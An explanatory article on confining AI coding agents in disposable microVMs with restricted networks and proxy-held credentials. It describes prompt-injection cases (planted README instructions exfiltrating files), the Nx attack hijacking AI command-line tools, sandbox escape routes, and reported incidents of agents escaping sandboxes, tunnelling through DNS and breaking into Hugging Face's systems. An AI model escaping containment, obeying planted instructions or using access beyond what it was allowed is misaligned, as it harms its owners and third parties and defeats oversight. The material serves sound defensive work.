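# Running AI agents' code in disposable virtual machines, with restricted networks and credentials held by a host proxy

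## Why code run by an agent is treated as hostile

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model writes and runs software to finish a task that a person has set. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". At each turn of the loop, the surrounding program sends the model the task and a record of all previous steps. The model returns a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or read a file. The program runs the tool and adds the output to the record. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its step limit.

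An agent on a developer's machine installs packages, edits files, runs commands and makes network requests, usually with the same permissions as the person who started it. *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, the University of Cambridge's guide for its engineers, notes that such a machine often holds cloud credentials, login keys and access to production systems.

One defence is to run the agent in a virtual machine that its owner deletes after the job, restrict that machine's network, and give the agent fake tokens, which a program outside the virtual machine swaps for real credentials in outgoing requests. This design assumes that any code the agent runs may be hostile, because the agent may follow instructions planted in text it reads, install a malicious package, or make a mistake. A compromised agent is one that acts against its owner's wishes for any of these reasons.

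### Planted instructions

Prompt injection steers an agent through instructions hidden in text it reads. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on in a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An issue report, a web page or a README (a software project's introductory file) can therefore carry commands as well as information.

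*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions planted in a README could make an agent leak a private file. The researchers added such instructions to 500 real READMEs and had an agent install the software. In the worst configurations, the file was sent to an outside server in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people asked to review READMEs for clarity identified the planted instruction as suspicious, though nobody had told them to look for an attack. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had replaced several times before the paper appeared, so the 85% figure applies to an outdated model.

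Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked instead for attacks already in circulation. They searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal secrets, and 24 addressed an agent that the project itself ran. Among the READMEs of two million popular repositories, only four contained an attack.

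They then replayed the 43 attacks against five current models. Four never complied. The fifth, a small, fast model of the kind suited to routine work on every new issue, carried out all or part of eight attacks. The largest Claude model returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which blocked the legitimate task along with the attack. Each model gave only one response per attack, with simulated tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks that unfold over several steps.

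The low count covers only concealed text, so it would miss instructions like those Kao and colleagues planted, which were in plain view and worded like ordinary setup steps. Still, a developer who runs a large current model on a well-known project is unlikely to meet a successful attack on any given day. But no one can guarantee that it won't happen, and the developer could lose every credential within the agent's reach. A barrier outside the model can stop an attack even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Kao and colleagues found that a second agent, OpenDevin, obeyed the planted instruction and wrote a correct command to send the file away, but the command failed only because the agent's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

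### The Nx attack

Malicious packages can do harm even if the model behaves as intended. On 26 August 2025, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), the first version appeared at 6:32 pm Eastern time, and npm removed the main package's malicious versions at 10:44 pm. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident, reports that Nx is normally installed about six million times a week.

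The compromised Nx packages contained a script that ran automatically on installation. It collected GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start and often include keys. It also looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, started them with their confirmation prompts switched off, and told them to list files likely to hold secrets. It then uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, called it one of the first documented attacks of this kind to abuse such agents.

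Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Inside the Credential Leak* (2025) both measure the damage. The two security companies used different collections of the leaked data, and their figures do not match.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the first leak | over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
| Distinct secrets | over 2,000, verified | 2,349 |
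| Victims with an agent installed | about 50% | 33% |
| Success of the hijacked agents | data taken in under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 systems produced the file list |
| Private repositories later made public | over 6,700 | 10,767 |

The agents contributed less than the publicity suggested. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files that the attacker took with the agents' help. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and in many other runs the agent searched only Nx's own folder. The ordinary script did most of the harm because it ran with all of the developer's access. Days later, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make the victims' private repositories public, which accounts for the last row of the table. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them.

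The incident matters to anyone running an agent mainly because agents routinely install packages. The maintainers listed AI agents among the less obvious ways the script could start, along with opening a code editor that had a certain Nx extension. Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, argued more broadly that an agent has the same access and credentials as the developer and no narrower identity to switch to, according to a report of its analysis by the Japanese technology outlet @IT.

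### Errors, and the limits of approval

An agent can also do damage with no attacker present. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists malware that arrives through hallucinated package names, when the model invents a plausible name and someone has published malware under it. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, the system that turns names such as github.com into numerical addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover that path.

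The most common safeguard is to ask a person before each action. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that people get used to the prompts and approve risky actions without reading them. The agent program can also check a command before it starts, but it cannot monitor or control other programs that the command launches. Agents launch such programs constantly because they have to run code to test it. NVIDIA therefore argues for controls at the level of the operating system, beneath the agent.

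### A running example

Consider an agent whose task is to fix a failing test in a private repository on GitHub and open a pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. It needs three things from outside:

- a package registry, from which it installs the project's dependencies
- a model API, the service through which the agent program sends its record to the language model
- a GitHub token, with which it opens the pull request.

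The README of one of the dependencies contains a planted instruction for the agent to send the project's source code and the token to the attacker's server. Nakibly and Babo found very few hidden attacks in READMEs, but an agent would encounter this one while doing what its owner asked.

The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every other program. A virtual machine, or guest, is a computer simulated in software, with its own kernel, running on a real computer called the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with a small kernel and few emulated devices, and it starts quickly enough for every job to have a new one.

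Egress is the guest's outgoing traffic. In network address translation (NAT), the host forwards the guest's outgoing connections under the host's own address, much as a home router does for household devices. A proxy is a program that receives requests and passes them on. A host proxy runs on the host, outside the guest, and can refuse or change the guest's traffic. It may use an allowlist, a list of destinations the guest can connect to, and refuse connections to all others or hold them for approval.

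Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with "https". TLS prevents anyone between the caller and the server from reading the content, and lets the caller check that it has reached the right server. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts instead of a password as proof of who is calling. It is usually sent in a header, one of the labelled lines before the content of a web request.

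### The threat model

In this threat model, the attacker controls everything inside the guest (the agent, every program it runs and the guest's kernel) but not the host, the host proxy or the person who approves connections. Ghosh and Prasakis both design for an agent that is already hostile, and for Prasakis it doesn't matter why it became hostile. Under this assumption, designers don't have to predict which model will obey which instruction, but a check running inside the guest offers no protection because a compromised agent could switch it off.

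Two boundaries protect the host, the data in the guest and the credentials. The boundary between guest and host keeps a compromised agent away from the host's files and from other projects on the machine. The boundary between the guest and the outside world keeps the guest's data, here the private source code, from leaving. Prasakis adds that this outer boundary protects other people's systems from the agent. The credentials need both boundaries, because they stay on the host, where an escape from the guest could expose them, and the proxy at the outer boundary determines which services receive them.

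The model does not cover some risks. Neither boundary shows whether the agent's fix is correct, and the Cambridge guide tells engineers to review the changes before merging them, whether or not the agent ran in a sandbox.

### One request, from the guest to GitHub and back

Suppose the agent has fixed the test, its branch is already on GitHub, and only the pull request remains to be opened. Ghosh's open-source system, Tracekit Box, has all the parts of the arrangement, and the request would travel through it as follows.

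1. The agent prepares a request to GitHub's API. In the header where the token belongs it puts a placeholder, the fake token that the guest holds in place of the real one.
2. The guest has no network card. A small forwarding program passes the request to the host proxy over vsock, a direct channel between guest and host.
3. The proxy finds GitHub's API on the allowlist, looks up its address, and checks that the address does not belong to the host or to a private network. A separate program on the host, the signer, then approves the connection and records the decision.
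4. The proxy connects to the address it has checked. It decrypts the guest's request, which it can do because the guest trusts a certificate authority that the proxy controls, and swaps the placeholder for the real token.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it on. GitHub receives an ordinary request with a valid token and opens the pull request.
6. GitHub's reply comes back through the proxy, which removes any copy of the token before the agent receives the reply.

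When the job is over, the owner stops the guest and deletes it.

If the agent obeys the README instead, it tries to connect to the attacker's server. That server is not on the allowlist, so the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it. Even with approval, the only token the agent could send is the placeholder. The outcome is worse if the planted instruction names a destination the job needs anyway. An agent could post private source code to a public page on GitHub, and the proxy would allow it because the host is approved and the token use is valid. The Nx script also sent its results to GitHub. Ghosh accepts that the system restricts which hosts the agent can contact but does not evaluate what it sends.

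### What NVIDIA's red team requires

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that tests systems by attacking them, has sorted the available controls by importance, and its list is a fair statement of the field's advice. It considers three of them mandatory:

- block network access to arbitrary sites
- block file writes outside the agent's workspace
- block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

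It makes six more recommendations. Owners should prevent the agent from reading files outside the workspace, and should sandbox the whole development environment and everything it starts. They should use virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. They should approve each exception individually, because one approval for all later cases is not adequate. They should supply secrets without exposing them to the agent, and should clean up or replace sandboxes so that code and secrets do not accumulate.

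A guest that holds only the project's files meets the second mandatory control almost automatically. The third is harder to meet because some configuration files sit inside the project folder and return to the host with the agent's work. These files can contain commands that later run outside any sandbox. Tracekit Box requires explicit consent before it copies back files that influence the next run or the host's automation. NVIDIA is stricter about the agent's own configuration and accepts only changes that a person makes by hand.

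The restricted network is the only part of this arrangement that NVIDIA lists as mandatory. NVIDIA recommends virtualization, mainly because a sandbox that shares the host's kernel leaves the host open to kernel exploits.

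## The case for a virtual machine over a sandbox on the host's own kernel

Those who prefer virtualization, as NVIDIA does, hold that untrusted code needs its own kernel. Docker Sandboxes, Tracekit Box and SideKernel, which Prasakis wrote for Macs, run the agent in a microVM on the owner's machine, and services such as E2B rent out microVMs in the cloud. Others hold that the host's kernel can confine an agent well enough if it enforces strict rules, and that this is much lighter than running a virtual machine. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime and the open-source tool nono take this approach.

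Of the 22 sandboxes Prasakis lists, twelve give the agent a separate kernel, seven share the host's kernel, and three are mixed or rely on a programming language's runtime. The list omits the sandboxes that come with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build. Prasakis counts those among the shared-kernel and language-level designs that dominate the market.

### Rules enforced by the host's kernel

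A program can calculate on its own, but it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. It makes these requests through system calls, and a kernel-rule sandbox adds a check at that point. On macOS, the mechanism is Seatbelt. On Linux, Landlock limits the files a program can use, and seccomp blocks chosen types of system call. Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, starts a program inside namespaces, which restrict its view of the machine's files, processes and network. According to Ghosh, sandbox-runtime combines this kind of confinement with a proxy that filters network traffic by domain.

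Suppose the agent follows an instruction in the planted README to read the developer's login key. The agent's process makes a system call to open the file, and the kernel rejects the call because the file is outside the permitted folders. Any program the agent starts inherits the same rules, which removes the weakness NVIDIA found in the agent program's own checks. The agent can't lift the rules either, because Landlock and Seatbelt restrictions stay in force once they are applied to a process.

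An attacker can get around such a sandbox by finding something the rules permit by mistake, such as a forgotten folder or a service that the agent can still contact, or by exploiting a bug in the kernel. A confined process can still make many kinds of system call, and the host's kernel runs its own code to answer each one. A serious bug in that code can give the attacker control of the kernel, which enforces the rules, so they no longer offer any protection.

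Whether this second route matters depends on the attacker one has in mind. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to a layered sandbox on a developer's own machine, defends against three failures:

- an agent reads a credentials file to save its user a step
- an agent obeys a planted request to paste in cloud keys
- a session inherits keys from environment variables.

None of them involves a kernel exploit, and neither did the Nx attack. Confining the Nx script to the project folder would have kept it from reaching token files elsewhere on the machine, but the owner would have had to clear the environment variables separately.

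Kernel rules also work on machines where a virtual machine is awkward or impossible. Tracekit Box will not start on a computer without hardware virtualization, and on a Mac it must run inside a Linux virtual machine.

Prasakis, who built a microVM sandbox, regards containers as weaker than microVMs but says the comparison is harder for Seatbelt, which shares the host's kernel but enforces its policy from inside that kernel. That comparison depends on the threat model, and Prasakis leaves it to a separate study.

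### Containers and gVisor

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in namespaces, usually with cgroups, a Linux feature that limits how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use. It looks like a separate machine from the inside, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that one container can exploit endangers the host and every other container. Recent Linux flaws let an ordinary user become the administrator, and Fedora Magazine concludes from them that containers are not a sufficient boundary for coding agents. It also doubts lighter sandboxes, citing CVE-2026-39861, a flaw that allowed escapes on more than one operating system.

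gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When code in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and does most of the work itself, with a smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor first and then find a host bug within reach of that smaller set. The interception slows programs down, and gVisor is still software on the host's kernel, with no hardware boundary beneath it.

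Kata Containers goes further and runs each container in its own lightweight virtual machine. Kubernetes' *Build Agents in a Safer Environment* presents an agent sandbox for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many computers. The operator can use either gVisor or Kata behind the sandbox's single interface.

### What an attacker must defeat to leave a virtual machine

With a virtual machine, the hostile code meets the guest's kernel first. To reach the host from there, an attacker would normally have to go through these steps:

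1. Take control of the guest's kernel. The threat model already concedes this step. Docker's *Isolation layers* goes as far as to give the agent administrator rights inside the guest, and relies on the virtual machine's boundary to protect the host.
2. Exploit the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host that creates the guest and imitates its devices. The guest sends data to those devices, and a bug in how the monitor handles the data could let the attacker run code on the host.
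3. Get past the restrictions on the monitor's process. The attacker now has a process on the host, but only with the rights that the owner gave the monitor.
4. Exploit the host's kernel through the system calls that the monitor is still allowed to make.

On Linux, an attacker could take a shorter route through KVM, a part of the host's kernel that the monitor relies on. KVM uses the processor's virtualization hardware to run the guest's code directly on the processor, and a serious bug in it could let the attacker go straight from the guest into the host's kernel. The guest can reach only a small part of that kernel, while a process in a container can reach much more, so Prasakis slightly overstates the protection in describing the kernel as unreachable from a microVM. *Firecracker* (2020) describes the gain as moving the critical interface from the operating system to hardware and "comparatively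 simpler software".

This extra isolation is worth having if the agent might look for a way out. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved. It also reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. Apache Magpie's list of failures covers a careless or gullible agent, but not one that can search for flaws in its own sandbox, or a malicious package that carries a kernel exploit. For the threat model used here, a separate kernel is the better choice.

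### Firecracker's few devices

Tracekit Box and E2B both use Firecracker, an open-source monitor that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed to run its customers' code. Docker wrote its own monitor, and SideKernel uses the virtualization framework built into macOS, so only the general points below apply to them.

Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. QEMU, the general-purpose alternative, imitates many more devices, including USB, video and audio hardware. Each imitated device is code on the host that processes data from the guest, so leaving out a device removes code that could contain bugs.

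AWS's announcement of Firecracker named only three devices: a network card, a disk, and a keyboard whose only button resets the machine. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* also lists a serial console for text, a source of random numbers and vsock. Firecracker has no USB, graphics, accelerators or direct access to the host's hardware, and no BIOS, the software that normally starts a PC. Tests that need a graphics processor therefore can't run in Tracekit Box.

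Firecracker emulates the guest's keyboard, console, disk and network card in its own code, but leaves the interrupt controllers and a timer to KVM, which is part of the host kernel (Unixism, *how aws firecracker works a deep dive*, 2019). KVM emulates them in the kernel because handing each event to a separate program would take longer. That device code therefore runs with the host kernel's full powers, and the restrictions on Firecracker's process don't apply to it.

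The guest in Tracekit Box has no network card, only disks and vsock. Programs on the host must read what arrives over vsock, so they become part of the boundary. Ghosh limits the size of each message, parses it strictly and checks every file path. Ghosh also fuzzed 15 parts of the system, feeding them large amounts of malformed input to expose bugs. This produced nine findings, six of them in the network proxy, and all nine have since been fixed. Even with a small monitor, the whole boundary can be large if the surrounding software is large, and Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of its own.

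### The system-call filter and the jailer

Two further layers restrict the Firecracker process, in case an attacker takes it over.

The first is a seccomp filter, the same Linux mechanism that kernel-rule sandboxes use on an agent. It is more effective here because Firecracker does a narrow, predictable job and needs few kinds of system call. An agent installs packages and runs arbitrary tests, so its filter has to allow many more.

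The second is the jailer, a separate program that sets up a confined environment and starts Firecracker inside it. According to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020), the jailer begins with elevated rights, which it needs to set up cgroups and a chroot, which makes one folder look like the entire disk. It then gives up those rights and replaces itself with Firecracker. From then on, Firecracker can use only what a more privileged program gives it, for example by copying a file into its folder.

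Tracekit Box keeps the default filter but does not yet run the jailer, so Firecracker runs without its own folder, namespaces or cgroups, and as the same user as the daemon (the background program that manages the guests). An attacker who took over Firecracker could try to open any file that this user can open, limited only by the filter.

The daemon is also exposed, because it accepts requests from any program that runs as its own user. Ghosh warns that such a program could approve its own network connections. He is referring to software that manages agents on the host, but a hijacked Firecracker process could do much the same unless the filter stopped it. The owner might then lose control of the network too because of one flaw in the monitor. The remedy is to run Firecracker under the jailer as a separate user with few rights, and Ghosh's code already has a place for the jailer's settings.

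Tracekit Box lacks a layer of protection that Firecracker's designers provided in case someone finds a flaw in Firecracker itself. The omission doesn't matter until that happens, but anyone who relies on Tracekit Box to run hostile code should know about it.

### Privileged services within the agent's reach

An attacker doesn't need to break a boundary if a powerful program on the other side accepts the attacker's requests. The usual example is Docker Engine, the background service that builds and runs containers. Programs control it by writing requests to a socket, which works like a file. The engine normally has administrator rights, so a program that can write to its socket can get access to nearly anything on the machine.

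Agents can need that socket for legitimate work. If the failing test in the running example needs a database, the project probably starts one in a container. Sharing the host's Docker socket with the sandbox is an easy way to allow this, but it defeats the isolation of both containers and microVMs. The Docker engine carries out the agent's ordinary requests with the engine's own rights on the host, so the guest's separate kernel doesn't restrict them.

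Docker solves this by running a second engine inside each guest. When the agent builds an image or starts the database, the request goes to that engine, and the new containers exist only within the guest. The agent cannot reach the engine on the host. A compromised agent can still take over the inner engine, but that gives it only the administrator rights it already had in the guest.

Docker notes an exception for some local servers that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect a model to outside programs, which agents often use for extra tools. Local MCP servers that the owner registers through Docker's gateway run on the host, outside the guest, and any containers they start use the host's engine. A hostile agent can send requests to these servers, so the owner should register only those that can do no harm in response.

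### Evidence from tests and incidents

Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute released in March 2026. In its tests, models escaped from containers through exposed Docker sockets, writable host folders and excessive privileges, but did not solve the kernel-level challenges.

Later evidence is less reassuring about the harder kind of flaw. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reported on tests in which OpenAI set teams of its most capable models against copies of its own research infrastructure. The conditions favoured the attackers, because OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible weaknesses. OpenAI is now disclosing vulnerabilities in "several microVM projects". Tom's Hardware does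 not name the projects or say how serious the flaws are, but the disclosures show that developers of microVMs in current use have missed flaws.

Guests on the same physical machine also share its hardware, so they are not completely isolated from each other. Tom's Hardware reports that agents in separate microVMs exchanged data without a network or shared files when OpenAI asked them to.

OpenAI also tested what would happen if the inner protections had already failed. It gave an agent full control of its host machine and checked whether the agent could still reach the internet. The same precaution makes sense on a smaller scale, because if a single host holds the guest, the proxy and the real credentials, only a control on another machine would remain after an escape.

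The best-known escape by AI agents did not, on the public record, depend on a weak kernel boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left an evaluation sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that OpenAI called the sandbox "highly isolated" without saying how it was isolated. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, their one permitted route to the network, and a stronger barrier between guest and host would not have closed that route.

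A product's clean record is also weak evidence that it is secure. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security study, found that none of the products it compared combined a microVM with continuous public fuzzing. Some products had no published vulnerabilities, but they also had no public fuzzing or academic study, so it may be that nobody has looked for any. The study does not rank the products overall.

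Fedora Magazine recommends microVMs for coding agents but warns that they are not completely secure. For software that might be dangerous, it prefers a full virtual machine or one in the cloud. The preference for a full virtual machine is debatable, since it usually has more devices than a microVM and so more code to attack. A cloud machine has a clearer advantage because code that escapes it would not be running on the developer's own computer.

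### A 0 to 4 scale for sandbox strength

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026 and still under community review, attempts to make such comparisons systematic. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including compute isolation, the network and credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. The table applies this scale to compute isolation, the layer that separates the agent from the host, using the scoring rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a fuller guide to the same scheme.

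| Score | What the score means | Designs at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | An agent that runs directly on the host |
| 1 | The confined process can get around the restriction | Any design with an escape hatch |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, and the operator can change it | Ordinary containers; namespaces alone |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Seatbelt, Landlock and seccomp, as in nono and Claude Code; gVisor |
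| 4 | The thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox | MicroVMs: E2B, Docker Sandboxes, Tracekit Box, SideKernel |

The taxonomy's author published the scores for E2B, nono and Claude Code. The scores for Tracekit Box and SideKernel are those the rules give any microVM. Bubblewrap would score 2 with namespaces alone and 3 with an added seccomp filter. The guide calls for a 4 when the code is untrusted and accepts a 2 or 3 for code that its owner wrote and reviewed. An agent's code is almost always untrusted, at least when it first runs.

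The rule about escape hatches is the most useful part. It caps a layer's score at 1 if the confined process can bypass it, however strong the layer is otherwise. A microVM with access to the host's Docker socket would presumably fall from 4 to 1, which reflects the actual risk far better than the label "microVM" does.

The scale gives the same score to setups that differ in important ways. Firecracker scores 4 with or without its jailer. gVisor and Landlock both score 3, although only gVisor adds another kernel that an attacker has to defeat. The definition of a 4 also overstates how well microVMs isolate the guest, because the guest can reach host code in the monitor and KVM.

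Each layer also gets a score from 0 to 3 for how finely the owner can adjust it, and kernel rules can score higher than a virtual machine on this measure. For file access, E2B scores 4 for strength but only 1 for fineness of control. nono scores 3 for both, since its rules can treat each file or folder differently.

Most of the published scores come from product documentation, and the guide treats such scores as preliminary. It supplies a program that tests a sandbox from the inside, but the program can wrongly report that some virtual machines provide no isolation. TechRadar adds that the scale has no layer for responses to a containment failure, such as shutting down automatically or replacing stolen credentials, and does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person.

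Strong compute isolation also doesn't secure the other layers. E2B scores 4 for compute isolation but 2 for its network and 1 for credentials, because the agent can read the owner's keys as environment variables. According to the taxonomy, the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and real credentials inside it, which gives "a false sense of security". In the running example, an agent in such a machine could send the project's source code and the GitHub token to the attacker's server without trying to escape.

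## The case for NAT-only networking

Guests often have open networks because NAT is the default in widely used virtual machine software. libvirt, a standard tool for managing virtual machines on Linux, sets up a NAT network when it is installed. QEMU also uses a form of NAT by default, as does Lima, which runs Linux guests on Macs and Linux computers.

People who run agents with NAT-only networking value its convenience. metachris.dev's *Safe Yolo Mode* (2026), a guide to running agents in libvirt guests with their confirmation prompts switched off, uses the default network for internet access. The agent can install packages, read documentation and call the model API right away, without the owner having to work out in advance which sites a job needs. In an informal survey by Prasakis, eight of 33 current and former sandbox users had trouble getting ports or networking to work, and no other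 difficulty was more common.

NAT also gives some protection, because machines outside the host cannot open a connection to the guest. Agents often start test servers and databases that have no password, and NAT prevents other people on an office or café network from reaching them.

### NAT compared with bridged networking

In bridged networking, the host connects the guest's virtual network card to the physical network, where the guest gets its own address like any other computer. According to libvirt's *Network XML format*, libvirt adds no firewall rules to a bridged network. Anyone on the local network can try to connect to the guest, and a hostile guest can claim another machine's address by sending forged messages to its neighbours.

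NAT is a better choice than bridging for an agent. Bridging suits a server that other machines need to reach, and metachris.dev suggests it for production, but no other machine needs to reach an agent that is fixing a test. Bridging also tends to fail on laptops, because wireless cards usually drop traffic that carries a hardware address other than their own. libvirt's developers created its virtual networks to get around this problem.

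### One connection, with its addresses

With NAT, the guest joins a private network that exists only inside the host. On libvirt's default network, 192.168.122.0/24, the host uses 192.168.122.1 and gives its guests addresses from 192.168.122.2 to 192.168.122.254.

Suppose the agent in the running example installs the project's dependencies. Its guest's address is 192.168.122.45, and the host's address on the home network is 192.168.1.20. The package registry is at 203.0.113.10, a made-up address. A port is a number that identifies one service or connection on a machine, and web servers use port 443 for encrypted traffic.

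1. The guest sends its first packet to the host, which acts as its router.
2. The host checks its forwarding rules. One of them accepts any packet from the guests' network, whatever its destination.
3. The host replaces the guest's address with its own and chooses a port for the connection. It records both versions in a table: 192.168.122.45 port 51000 is now 192.168.1.20 port 40112, in a connection to 203.0.113.10 port 443.
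4. The registry replies to the address and port that it received. The host finds the matching entry, restores the guest's address and port, and passes the reply to the guest.

| Packet | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Request, leaving the guest | 192.168.122.45, port 51000 | 203.0.113.10, port 443 |
| Request, leaving the host | 192.168.1.20, port 40112 | 203.0.113.10, port 443 |
| Reply, reaching the host | 203.0.113.10, port 443 | 192.168.1.20, port 40112 |
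| Reply, reaching the guest | 203.0.113.10, port 443 | 192.168.122.45, port 51000 |

The home router makes a similar change between the host and the internet, so the registry actually receives the household's public address.

An unsolicited packet has no entry in the NAT table, so if it arrives at the host's address, the host treats it as traffic for itself and does not pass it to the guest. A machine on the home network could instead send a packet through the host to the guest's address, 192.168.122.45, but libvirt's rules reject packets from outside unless they belong to a connection the guest has already opened.

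### Which destinations plain NAT allows

The products differ in what else they let through. The table covers their default settings, with no extra firewall rules.

| Destination or direction | libvirt's NAT network | QEMU's user-mode network | Lima's default network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other machines on the home or office network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Services on the host | Yes, if the host's firewall allows it | Yes, including private local services | Yes, including private local services |
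| A cloud machine's metadata address | Yes, if the host is in a cloud | Yes, if the host is in a cloud | Yes, if the host is in a cloud |
| Other guests | Yes, on the same virtual network | Not directly | Not directly |
| Connections from outside to the guest | No, unless the owner forwards a port | No, unless the owner forwards a port | No, except through forwarded ports |

libvirt's introduction to networking puts the outgoing side plainly: NAT guests "can make any outgoing network connection they like". That includes connections to printers, file servers and the router's settings page, because libvirt's forwarding rule does not distinguish the local network from the internet.

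The same rule covers the metadata address, usually 169.254.169.254, where a cloud machine can get its own settings and often temporary credentials. NAT puts the host's address on the guest's packets, so a request from the guest appears to come from the host. Unless the cloud provider has its own protection against this, a compromised agent could get the host's credentials.

A guest on Lima's default network has an address that even the host cannot reach. Lima can use Apple's NAT instead, which gives the guest an address that the host can reach, according to Lima's *VMNet networks*. Apple's *vmnet*, the documentation for the underlying networking software on Macs, also describes a host mode, in which guests can communicate with the host and with other guests in the same mode. An owner who moves an agent from Linux to a Mac should therefore test each row again.

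### Services that listen only on the host

Programs often accept connections only at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. Developers run databases, dashboards and local language models this way, often without a password, because they expect only programs on the same computer to connect.

A guest on libvirt's NAT network reaches the host through 192.168.122.1 or the host's address on the local network, so it cannot connect to a service that listens only on loopback. The host's firewall may restrict access further. On hosts that run firewalld, a common Linux firewall program, libvirt by default lets guests reach only the services they need to get an address, look up names and boot over the network, plus SSH for remote login.

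According to QEMU's *Network emulation*, user-mode networking needs no administrator rights on the host, because an ordinary program does all the network processing. That program receives the guest's packets and opens its own connections on the guest's behalf. To the rest of the host, these connections look like those of any other local program.

ccvm's *Slirp host-loopback reachability* describes what this means for ccvm, a project that runs agents in QEMU guests. QEMU gives the guest a gateway at 10.0.2.2 and sends connections for that address to the host's loopback. ccvm's developers tested this from inside a guest and got an answer from the host's own remote-login service. The guest gains no access to the host's files this way, but it can contact every unprotected service that its owner considered private, including services in a second guest that the owner has made available on the host.

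Lima's default network also lets the guest reach services on the host's loopback, through 192.168.5.2. Lima's *Default user-mode network* recommends turning this access off for guests that run untrusted code, using a setting added in version 2.3. The setting works only with Apple's virtualization and does not block access to services that listen on all of the host's addresses. It also blocks access to any proxy on the host's loopback, so an owner who relies on one must connect the guest to it another way.

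### Why blocking incoming connections does little against a compromised agent

NAT limits incoming connections to the guest but barely restricts outgoing ones. That suits an owner who trusts the software in the guest and is worried about outside attackers. The threat model for agents is nearly the reverse, because the hostile code is already running inside the guest and trying to send data out.

If the agent in the running example obeys the planted README, NAT forwards its packets to the attacker's server just as it forwarded those to the package registry. The Nx script's upload to GitHub would also have passed through NAT.

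Once the guest has opened a connection, data can pass in both directions, so an attacker can send new instructions in the replies without ever connecting to the guest. Useful tools such as Tailscale, which links a person's devices in a private network, work on the same principle. metachris.dev recommends Tailscale for reaching the guest from anywhere and notes that it works behind NAT without port forwarding. A guest that joins such a network may also be able to reach the owner's other devices, so the owner should restrict what the guest can contact there.

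Forwarded ports pose a smaller risk. SideKernel automatically forwards each port that a program opens in the guest to the Mac's loopback address. This saves the owner a configuration step, but Prasakis lists it as an accepted risk because a malicious agent could use it to present a hostile service to programs on the host. An owner who does not need to view the agent's test server could choose a sandbox that forwards only the ports they name.

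INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes a developer who reached the same conclusion after putting coding agents in a Lima virtual machine with few private files. The developer realised that the virtual machine could still send any web request and read untrusted pages. Plain NAT also doesn't meet NVIDIA's mandatory control on network access.

### Firewall rules for private and metadata addresses

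Owners who want to keep NAT can close several rows of the table with firewall rules. The usual rules refuse new connections from the guest to these ranges:

- 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16, the private addresses that home and office networks use
- 169.254.0.0/16, which contains the usual metadata address
- fc00::/7 and fe80::/10, the corresponding ranges in IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system.

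If a job needs to reach one private machine, such as a company's package server, the owner can add an exception for that machine and port. The remaining rules still protect everything else on the local network.

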